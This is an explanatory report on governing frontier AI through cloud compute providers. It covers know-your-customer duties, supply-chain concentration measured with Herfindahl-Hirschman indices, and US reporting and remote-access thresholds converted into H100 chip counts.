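# Compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation: how concentration in chips and clusters affects enforcement

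## AI chips, clusters and the idea of regulating through compute providers

A compute provider is a firm that supplies large amounts of AI computing power to customers or to its own AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known examples. Since 2023, several AI governance researchers have proposed that governments regulate the most capable AI systems partly through these firms. The law would require a provider to identify who is using its machines for very large jobs, keep records of that use, and report some of it to the authorities. Banks already have similar duties to help prevent money laundering.

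The proposal to regulate AI through compute providers responds to an enforcement problem. A law might require developers to report every training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) above a certain size. If a developer doesn't report a run and nobody outside the company knows about it, the regulator has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a state can only penalise a violation it knows about. By its account, until late 2023 only the companies knew the details of their largest runs, and the US government typically learned of a new model after its developer had announced it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) also casts doubt on the reports that companies do make, because AI firms have growing incentives to obscure their results.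 It argues that the rules at the time, US Executive Order 14110 and the EU's draft AI Act, provided no practical means of spot-checking or gathering evidence.

So the regulator needs a second source of information, and the hardware is an obvious place to look for one.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for AI calculations. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first developed GPUs to render images, and researchers began using them to train AI models around 2010 to 2012. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who holds it, counts GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips. It judges that these provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

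A cluster is a set of AI chips linked by a fast network to work on one task. It sits in a data centre, an industrial building that supplies power, cooling and connections. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced. Its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

One task can take thousands of chips because it involves so many calculations. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A chip performing an illustrative 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to complete them. Twenty thousand such chips would need 58 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak. The chips work on shares of the same problem and must keep exchanging results, so developers want them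 on one fast network and usually in one place.

The number of chips has grown because developers' demand for computing has risen faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, while the performance a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Over two years, the computing in a large training run therefore grows sixteenfold, while the computing a fixed budget buys only about doubles. Developers have made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters. These rates date from early 2024, but the growth has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100 chips. This figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, including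 experiments and service to about a billion users, so it does not directly measure the size of a single training run.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Few developers can build on this scale themselves. The upfront cost is very high, large operators run chips more cheaply than small ones, and big orders have taken months or years to arrive. Many developers therefore rent hardware through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer uses the hardware remotely and chooses what to run on it. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from hyperscalers, the few firms that run very large data centres worldwide, and from neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

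Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. This helps a regulator less when the owner and the developer are part of the same company. Google DeepMind's chips belong to its parent company, Google, and Meta's AI laboratory is in a similar position. In such cases, the regulator cannot treat the owner as an independent source of information about the developer, even if the two are separate on paper.

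An AI chip passes through a long supply chain before a developer can use it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips, fabricates it with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The processor also needs fast memory, and the most advanced products include high-bandwidth memory in the same package. US export controls concentrated on processors until December 2024, when they began to treat high-bandwidth memory as a separate point of control, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where a compute provider operates them and sells access or allots it to its own staff. The developer then uses them to train and run its models.

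Each of these steps has few suppliers. At the provider's step, Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Unlike the chip designer and the manufacturer, the provider also has a continuing relationship with the user, so it knows who is currently paying to use a chip, while Nvidia may know only who bought it.

### The bank as a model

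A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that the law requires to check, record or report what its customers do. Banks are the standard example. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank must establish the identity of a company opening an account and of the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then assesses the risk, examines customers who seem risky more closely, monitors how customers use their accounts, and reports suspicious activity to the government, which in the United States means the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. International standards from the Financial Action Task Force rule out anonymous accounts and call for countries to prevent bank secrecy laws from obstructing these measures. The state can monitor millions of transactions without posting an official in every branch because banks have to process those transactions anyway.

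Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recall that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split their payments across days or accounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

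The Bank of Boston episode is good evidence that penalties lead banks to file reports, but it doesn't show whether those reports reduced money laundering.

### From customer checks to a theory of compute

The idea of customer checks for cloud firms predates 2023. A 2021 US executive order had told the Commerce Department to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify account holders' identities, to counter malicious cyber activity, and Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in advanced AI. Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They were partly motivated by a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a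 blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would reduce US providers' market share and push China towards its own hardware. They preferred to let the rentals continue under supervision. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which is not possible once a chip has been exported.

Egan and Heim's scheme is based on a threshold of total operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they have rented out, so they can estimate how many operations a customer could have performed without looking at its code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. They expected few borderline cases, because customers tend to use either far less computing than a frontier developer or about as much. Large orders also usually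 go through a sales team, which has its own reasons to identify who is paying.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave a more general reason for regulating hardware. They identified four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, since large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in buildings that use noticeably large amounts of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. They rated the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties.

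| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The "high" and "low" ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the contrast between a chip and a file is hard to dispute. Detectability is the weak point. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but Sastry and colleagues concede that they do not show what is running inside. Most data centres host a good deal of work unrelated to AI. To learn more, a regulator needs the owner to monitor the machines and report on their use.

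In March 2024, Heim and colleagues treated compute providers as regulatory intermediaries that could secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. They argue that this should lighten the burden of regulation for two reasons. One provider typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator can reach all of them through it. The scale of a customer's use also already separates the few developers of interest from other customers. Banks sort their customers in a similar way, and there are far more banks than providers able to support frontier AI. Their scheme is meant to complement rules on AI developers and also covers companies that keep their computing in-house. They present it as a conceptual model and do not claim it is a finished policy.

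Regulators have since adopted parts of the idea of regulating AI through compute providers. Under a US rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters to keep records of the customer checks that foreign data centres carry out, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The argument in five premises

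The case for regulating through compute providers comes down to this:

1. A small number of firms hold most of the computing capacity suited to frontier AI.
2. Developers cannot do frontier work without capacity on that scale.
3. The firms that hold it can observe the facts a regulator needs, such as who the customer is and how much computing it has used.
4. Those firms will report what they observe truthfully.
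5. Customers cannot readily go elsewhere.

Therefore a regulator can enforce reporting rules on many AI developers by placing duties on a few firms.

The first two premises depend on each other, since concentrated ownership doesn't help a regulator if developers can do dangerous work on a few hundred chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports the second premise by observing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) itself gives a counterexample. AlphaFold 2 outperformed humans at predicting the shapes of proteins with less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss a specialised model of that size, even if it were dangerous. *Beyond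 Training* (2026) attributes a different objection to Alexander, that capable open-weight models make this kind of governance partly obsolete. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so people can run them without a large cloud provider. This objection applies more to supervising the use of AI than to supervising its training, since somebody had to train the open model first, probably on a large cluster.

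On the third premise, it seems easier for a provider to establish who a customer is and how much compute it uses than what it uses the compute for. Egan and Heim accept that a provider will often struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing. Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, as arguing that KYC duties on cloud firms are incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation chiefly protect individuals and restrict information about companies much less. That seems right for chip-hours but is less convincing for identity checks, because the records that Egan and Heim propose that providers collect include the birth dates and home addresses of a customer's owners.

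The fourth premise extends the original problem along the supply chain, because the regulator now relies on the provider's word as well as the developer's. If the two are separate companies, the regulator gains a second account to compare with the first and has fewer firms to audit. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers understand their systems far better than a new regulator would, and could neglect their duties for some time before anybody noticed. They recommend substantial penalties and rewards for whistleblowers, roughly the measures that were needed with banks.

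Structuring is also a problem for the fifth premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among several providers or countries. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is lightest. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to move, so even if few customers left, the regulator could miss the cases it most wanted to see.

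## How concentrated each step of the compute supply chain is

The case for regulating through compute providers starts with the claim that a few firms hold most of the computing capacity suited to frontier AI. Some steps of the supply chain have only one supplier. Ownership of the finished chips is considerably less concentrated, but estimates of the difference depend on what the analyst counts.

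### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the firm with half the market contributes about two-thirds of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Some authors write the shares as fractions, which turns 3,800 into 0.38 and gives a monopoly a score of 1.

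Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 2.6. US antitrust agencies use the HHI to decide which mergers to look at closely. Since 2023 they have treated a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

Analysts rarely know every firm's share. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores the steps of the AI supply chain on this scale by adding the squared shares of the firms that a source names. This leaves out the small remainder, so the results are minimum values. The same method works when only the leading firm's share is known, since a firm with 86 per cent of a market contributes 7,396 by itself.

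### From lithography machines to cloud rental

Most of the figures below are market-research estimates for 2025 that Akimitsu compiled. The ownership row draws on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Where the table gives only a minimum, that figure is the square of the largest share.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
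| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | at least 8,464, by country |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Ownership of installed AI chips | 25% (Google), 71% (top five) | about 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Cloud infrastructure services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, so the concentration index for these machines is at its maximum.

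The fabrication figure is harder to interpret because it is Taiwan's share of leading-edge production, not the share of TSMC or any other single firm. A government worried about a blockade or an earthquake may still find the country's share more useful. Akimitsu's text also takes the figure from a 2021 report, although the note to the table describes all the figures as 2025 market data. TSMC alone performs about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one product.

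Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply all high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu gives only the leader's share, but shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of exactly 4,174. A market with that index is about as concentrated as one divided equally among 2.4 firms.

The 86 per cent share for accelerators is the least reliable figure in the table. Akimitsu attributes it to the 2021 report in one place and to unnamed analysts' estimates in another, and publishes no HHI for this step. The firm is presumably Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 per cent of total AI computing capacity, and that Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. A 60 per cent share adds 3,600 to the HHI, less than half what an 86 per cent share adds. Both figures could be right if the higher one refers to chips sold on the open market, because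 Google and Amazon have mostly used the chips they design in their own data centres, and Epoch AI's estimate includes those chips.

In cloud rental, three firms take 63 per cent of revenue and the index is 1,410. These figures cover all rented infrastructure, including ordinary business computing that needs no AI chips, and Akimitsu classes them as a proxy for installed computing capacity. The ranking of firms is probably the same for AI, even if the exact shares differ. Epoch AI judges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies overall, are almost certainly also the three largest AI clouds.

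### Who owns the installed chips

Ownership is the step that matters most for supervising providers. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from company revenues, then divides them among buyers using company statements, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, not the developer's. It converts all chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on their peak speed on 8-bit calculations. This ignores differences in memory and software, so two holdings with the same number of H100 equivalents may not be equally useful.

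By this method, Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for the other large owners. Microsoft held just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The article's description of the chips Amazon uses conflicts with Epoch AI's own, so the figures call for some caution, but they are consistent with the 71 per cent combined share that Epoch AI publishes for the five firms. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the total, the total is about 20 million, and the five shares are about 25, 17.5, 12.5, 11 and 5 per cent, which add up to 71.

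Squaring and adding those five shares gives an HHI of about 1,240. The remaining 29 per cent belongs to Chinese companies (just over 5 per cent between them), neoclouds, the developer xAI, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but judges that the largest neocloud, CoreWeave, is smaller than any of the five hyperscalers. Even if the whole remainder were held in blocks of 5 per cent, about Oracle's share, the HHI would reach only about 1,380.

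Five companies hold more than two-thirds of the computing power in AI chips, but ownership of the chips is not highly concentrated by the standard that antitrust agencies apply to mergers.

Ownership is more concentrated when grouped by country. All five hyperscalers are American, and a US share of at least 71 per cent contributes more than 5,000 to the index. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among the developers of frontier models. Their index was around 490 in 2025 when measured by firm, but when measured by country, China's 48 per cent of new models and America's 41 per cent alone contribute almost 4,000. The concentration of chip owners in the United States helps the US government, which can place duties on companies based there. However, the figures are based on where companies have their headquarters. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't track where the chips are, and American hyperscalers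 fairly often build abroad.

### The measure a regulator needs

Antitrust agencies look at concentration to judge whether firms could raise prices or shut out rivals. A regulator enforcing reporting rules instead needs to know how many firms it must supervise to cover most of the relevant computing power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can be a poor guide to that number.

Two markets with almost the same HHI can require a regulator to supervise very different numbers of firms. A market of eight equal firms has an HHI of 1,250, while a market in which one firm has 35 per cent and 65 firms have 1 per cent each has an HHI of 1,290. To cover 70 per cent of the market, a regulator would have to supervise six firms in the first case and 36 in the second.

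The combined share of the largest few firms, which economists call a concentration ratio, is therefore closer to what the regulator needs. Regulating five firms would cover 71 per cent of AI chips, but reaching 90 per cent would take at least four more firms if each held 5 per cent. It would probably take many more, since Epoch AI counts at least dozens of neoclouds beyond the largest ones.

A concentration measure can also mislead if it counts business relationships without accounting for their size. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They began with 36 model providers, searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract relationships such as supply, investment and partnership. The network is useful for finding out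 who depends on whom, although public documents leave out private deals. A concentration index based on these links would behave very differently from one based on market shares, because an order for a hundred thousand chips and a small pilot project can each appear as one link.

A made-up case shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the hardware firms in a network have 100 links in total. The firm that sells 86 per cent of the chips has 20 of these links, and forty small firms have two each. The HHI of the links is 400 + 160 = 560, or 0.056 with shares as fractions, while the HHI of chip sales is at least 7,396. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the hardware business was competitive. A regulator could reasonably use a map like the one Cen and colleagues made to learn which developers rent from which providers, but should use other sources to learn how much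 capacity each provider holds.

Measured concentration also depends on which total is used. Network World cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that hyperscale operators have 48 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds. The 63 per cent figure for cloud services is three firms' share of rental revenue, and the 71 per cent figure is five firms' share of AI computing power. A regulator would want the share of capacity in clusters big enough for a reportable training run, which none of these figures quite measures.

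Epoch AI's ownership total of 71 per cent overstates how much computing power sits with independent providers, for at least two reasons. It includes chips used to choose advertisements, rank videos or answer search queries, and Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top frontier developers. It also includes Meta, which owns 11 per cent and has no cloud business. The other four hyperscalers do rent out chips and own about 60 per cent, but they keep an unknown part of that for themselves, so the share that outside developers could rent from them must be lower.

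### Neoclouds and custom chips since 2023

Neoclouds have grown quickly, and hyperscalers have designed their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. Both developments might have been expected to reduce concentration.

Ownership became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The comparison starts in 2024 because Epoch AI's data on Google's chips begin only in 2023 and its earlier totals were unstable. Epoch AI also estimates that total computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the capacity of neoclouds and other owners grew roughly sixfold between those two quarters, even though their share fell from 37 to 29 per cent.

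Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, however, seems to be falling. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises were 195 per cent higher than a year before, against 71 per cent for hyperscalers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion, or 44 per cent, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

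The growth rate is misleading because it is measured from an unusually weak quarter. S&P Global (2026) gives the same breakdown for the quarter to July 2026, along with growth rates that let us calculate the figures for a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said its top five customers provided a little over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Together these sources give the following shares for customers other than hyperscalers.

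| Quarter ending | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from other customers |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 31% |
| January 2026 | just under 50% |
| July 2026 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 44% |

The share of Nvidia's sales going to customers other than hyperscalers rose by 13 percentage points between the two October quarters, but by only 4 points between the two July quarters. It slipped slightly from July to October 2026 because sales to hyperscalers grew faster. Based on analysts' estimates, Epoch AI attributes 48 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, and roughly 5 per cent to Oracle. This left about 47 per cent for everyone else, slightly more than in late 2026. Nvidia hasn't always grouped its customers in the same way, so small differences mean little. The sales figures are volatile and give no good evidence of a lasting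 shift away from hyperscalers.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says about half of the company's data center business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, but counting all of it as neocloud business would overstate the neoclouds' share. These customers include government-backed "sovereign" projects, regional neoclouds, businesses with their own equipment, and sites cut off from outside networks for security (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). Epoch AI puts sovereign projects at around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but notes that private companies seem to own most of them and that some of those companies are neoclouds. The neoclouds' share can't be calculated from these categories.

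A chip that a neocloud owns may still serve a hyperscaler. Meta has signed a deal with CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, whose contracts are with Microsoft. Counting owners would make the market look more dispersed than it is from the customer's side.

Custom chips have made the supply of AI chips less concentrated but the ownership of computing power more concentrated. They have reduced Nvidia's share of computing power to a little over 60 per cent, by Epoch AI's figure, but the firms that had them made were already among the largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provide the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). That is about a fifth of the world's AI computing power and probably more than everything Microsoft owns. Epoch AI attributes Google's place as the largest owner to its TPUs.

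In a rough calculation, removing Google's 4 million H100-equivalents in TPUs from both its holding and the world total lowers the five hyperscalers' share of ownership from 71 to about 64 per cent. Google would surely have bought more Nvidia chips without TPUs, so the true effect is probably smaller. The calculation gives little sign that custom chips have made providers more numerous or more equal.

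That might change if the designers sell these chips to others. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. The sales would reduce Google's share of the chips, but a developer that bought them would become its own compute provider.

### Controlling supply and supervising use

Concentration among upstream suppliers lets a state control whether others can get chips at all, while concentration among compute providers leaves a regulator with only a few firms to supervise. Advocates of compute governance often cite both, but they support different policies, and either can exist without the other.

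China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 9,804 for this gallium production. The Chinese government began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. But gallium refiners don't know who is training AI models, so regulators could not learn of training runs by supervising refineries.

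Akimitsu also explains why a supplier that controls a cheap input has power mainly through refusing to sell it. When an input's price rises by a small percentage, the cost of the finished product rises by that percentage times the input's share of total cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a 10 per cent increase in its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.01 per cent. A chipmaker would hardly notice that increase, but it could not make the chip without gallium.

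The political scientists Farrell and Newman, whom Akimitsu cites, describe two kinds of power that a state can gain from the central points of an economic network. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to deny others access, and the "panopticon effect" is the power to gather information from what passes through. ASML and TSMC are good chokepoints, but a state can learn little from them about how people use AI. A cloud provider offers both kinds of power.

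If Nvidia supplied every AI chip in the world but sold them to 2,000 small data centre companies of equal size, chip design would score 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and ownership would score 5. The US government could stop exports by giving orders to one company, but a regulator that wanted reports on training would have to check 2,000 firms. If instead ten equal chip designers in ten countries all sold to the same five cloud companies, no single government could cut off the supply of chips, but a regulator with authority over the cloud companies would have only five to supervise.

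The supply chain is concentrated at both ends, but far more so upstream. The steps from lithography to accelerators have few effective competitors on nearly any measure, while chip ownership has an HHI equivalent to that of seven or eight equal firms. Evidence that only ASML can build a certain machine is therefore a good argument for export controls but a weak one for placing reporting duties on cloud companies. The case for those duties depends on the provider figures, which show less concentration and are less certain.

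A government that controls the supply of chips can sometimes influence foreign providers outside its jurisdiction, because they still need the chips. The US rule of November 2026 works partly in this way, through the records that chip exporters are expected to keep.

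## Which firms a reporting threshold covers

Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, but a law still needs a numerical threshold to define which firms it covers. The United States has written three such thresholds into its rules since 2023. Executive Order 14110 had two of them, a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second and a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses access to 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. These thresholds use different units, but when converted to Nvidia H100 chips, the cluster threshold is more than a hundred times the remote-access threshold.

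### The thresholds in H100 chips

At its peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Dividing the cluster threshold by that speed gives the number of chips:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the numerical precision of the operations counted. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a cluster would reach the threshold at about 50,000 chips if the regulator counted 8-bit operations. The other calculations here also use the 16-bit speed.

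A training run requires two more assumptions: how long it lasts, and what share of their peak speed the chips actually achieve, which engineers call utilisation. Heim and colleagues assume 90 days and 34 per cent. The calculation then goes:

90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.61 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁶ ÷ (2.61 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues give a different figure, around 60,000 H100s, but under the same assumptions that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold. Their figure would be right if utilisation were about 22 per cent, so it is either a mistake or depends on something they don't state. The difference affects how many firms are counted as covered, since more firms have at least 38,000 chips than have at least 60,000.

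Neither number is a minimum, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. At 34 per cent utilisation the run takes about 3.4 million chip-days, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 34 days, 20,000 chips would need almost six months, and 5,000 would need nearly two years.

For the remote-access threshold, the first step is to score one chip. TPP multiplies peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation:

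989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch for a figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Multiplying by bit length also removes the ambiguity in the cluster threshold, because an H100 does twice as many operations when the bit length is halved, so its score stays the same.

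| Threshold | What it measures | H100 chips | Time those chips need for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second | Peak speed of one cluster | About 100,000 | 34 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | Work done in one training run | About 38,000 | 90 days |
| 12 million TPP | Access given to certain foreign customers | About 750 | More than 12 years |

In 90 days, a customer with 750 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the training threshold and far too few for a frontier training run. That is still far more than training AlphaFold 2 took, so the customer could train a capable specialised model.

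### Hardware, work and customers

The chip counts don't determine which firms have to report, because the three thresholds measure different things. An owner would have to report any cluster that reaches the speed threshold, even if the machines sat idle. The training threshold depends on how the machines are used, so a company with 200,000 chips that only rank videos would never reach it.

Whether the remote-access rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, plus Macau. It does not cover a hyperscaler with millions of chips and no customers from these places, but a data centre in Thailand with 1,000 chips may need a licence if it rents them all to one Chinese company.

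Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer's access or to all customers' combined access. National Law Review describes access for "a company" headquartered in one of these places, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". If all such customers count together, ten of them renting 80 chips each would take a data centre over the limit. Capacity at "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them, counts together. Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to check whether the rule would treat them as one.

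A low threshold tied to the customer's nationality partly answers an objection from before the 2023 order. The technology blog Interconnected argued that if the aim is to stop foreign adversaries, the amount of computing is the wrong trigger. An American regulator would presumably want to know about even a tiny job that a blacklisted company ran on US chips. The 2026 rule depends first on who the customer is, but it still exempts small jobs.

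### The firms above each threshold in late 2026

Much of the public evidence on large clusters comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and public documents. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives Epoch's ranking of operating sites. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis serving its AI developer xAI, ranks first, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. That is about eleven times the cluster threshold, and enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days.

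Sites of more than 100,000 chips are no longer unusual. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026. Together they had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, an average of just under 200,000 per site. By 18 November, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites, 76 of them in operation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Some of the increase may come from better cataloguing.

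Those are counts of sites, and a big company owns several. They are also incomplete, because the 12 million chips made up only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Some of the sites with the rest could also be above the threshold.

For companies without a site in Kiplinger's top five, the evidence is less direct. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as having more advanced chips than nearly any other cluster. Chinese companies had about 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, names Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance as China's major spenders on AI infrastructure. If those four owned all the Chinese capacity in equal shares, each would have about 250,000 H100 equivalents, probably spread over several sites. Three of the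 sites in Liang's top 60 are Chinese, so at least one of these firms may well have a cluster above the threshold.

All the figures in the table are estimates in H100 equivalents, and the last two columns are judgements based on them.

| Type | Firm | Estimated holding | A cluster of 100,000? | 38,000 for a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Amazon | 818,000 at New Carlisle, Indiana (Kiplinger) | Yes | Yes |
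| Hyperscaler | Microsoft | 769,000 at Fayetteville, Georgia (Kiplinger) | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperscaler | Google | 637,000 at Pryor, Oklahoma (Kiplinger) | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperscaler | Meta | 2.25 million in all, end of 2025 (Network World) | Very likely | Yes |
| Hyperscaler | Oracle | Just over 1 million in all, end of 2025 (Network World) | Very likely | Yes |
| Developer with its own cluster | SpaceX (xAI) | 1.1 million at Colossus 2 (Kiplinger) | Yes | Yes |
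| Neocloud | CoreWeave | Less than any of the five hyperscalers (Epoch AI) | Likely | Very likely |
| Neocloud | Dozens of smaller firms | No breakdown by firm | A few, perhaps | Some |
| Chinese cloud firms | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | About 1 million among all Chinese companies, end of 2025 (from Epoch AI's share) | Possibly | Likely |
| Public supercomputers | National laboratories | No separate total | Uncertain | Uncertain |

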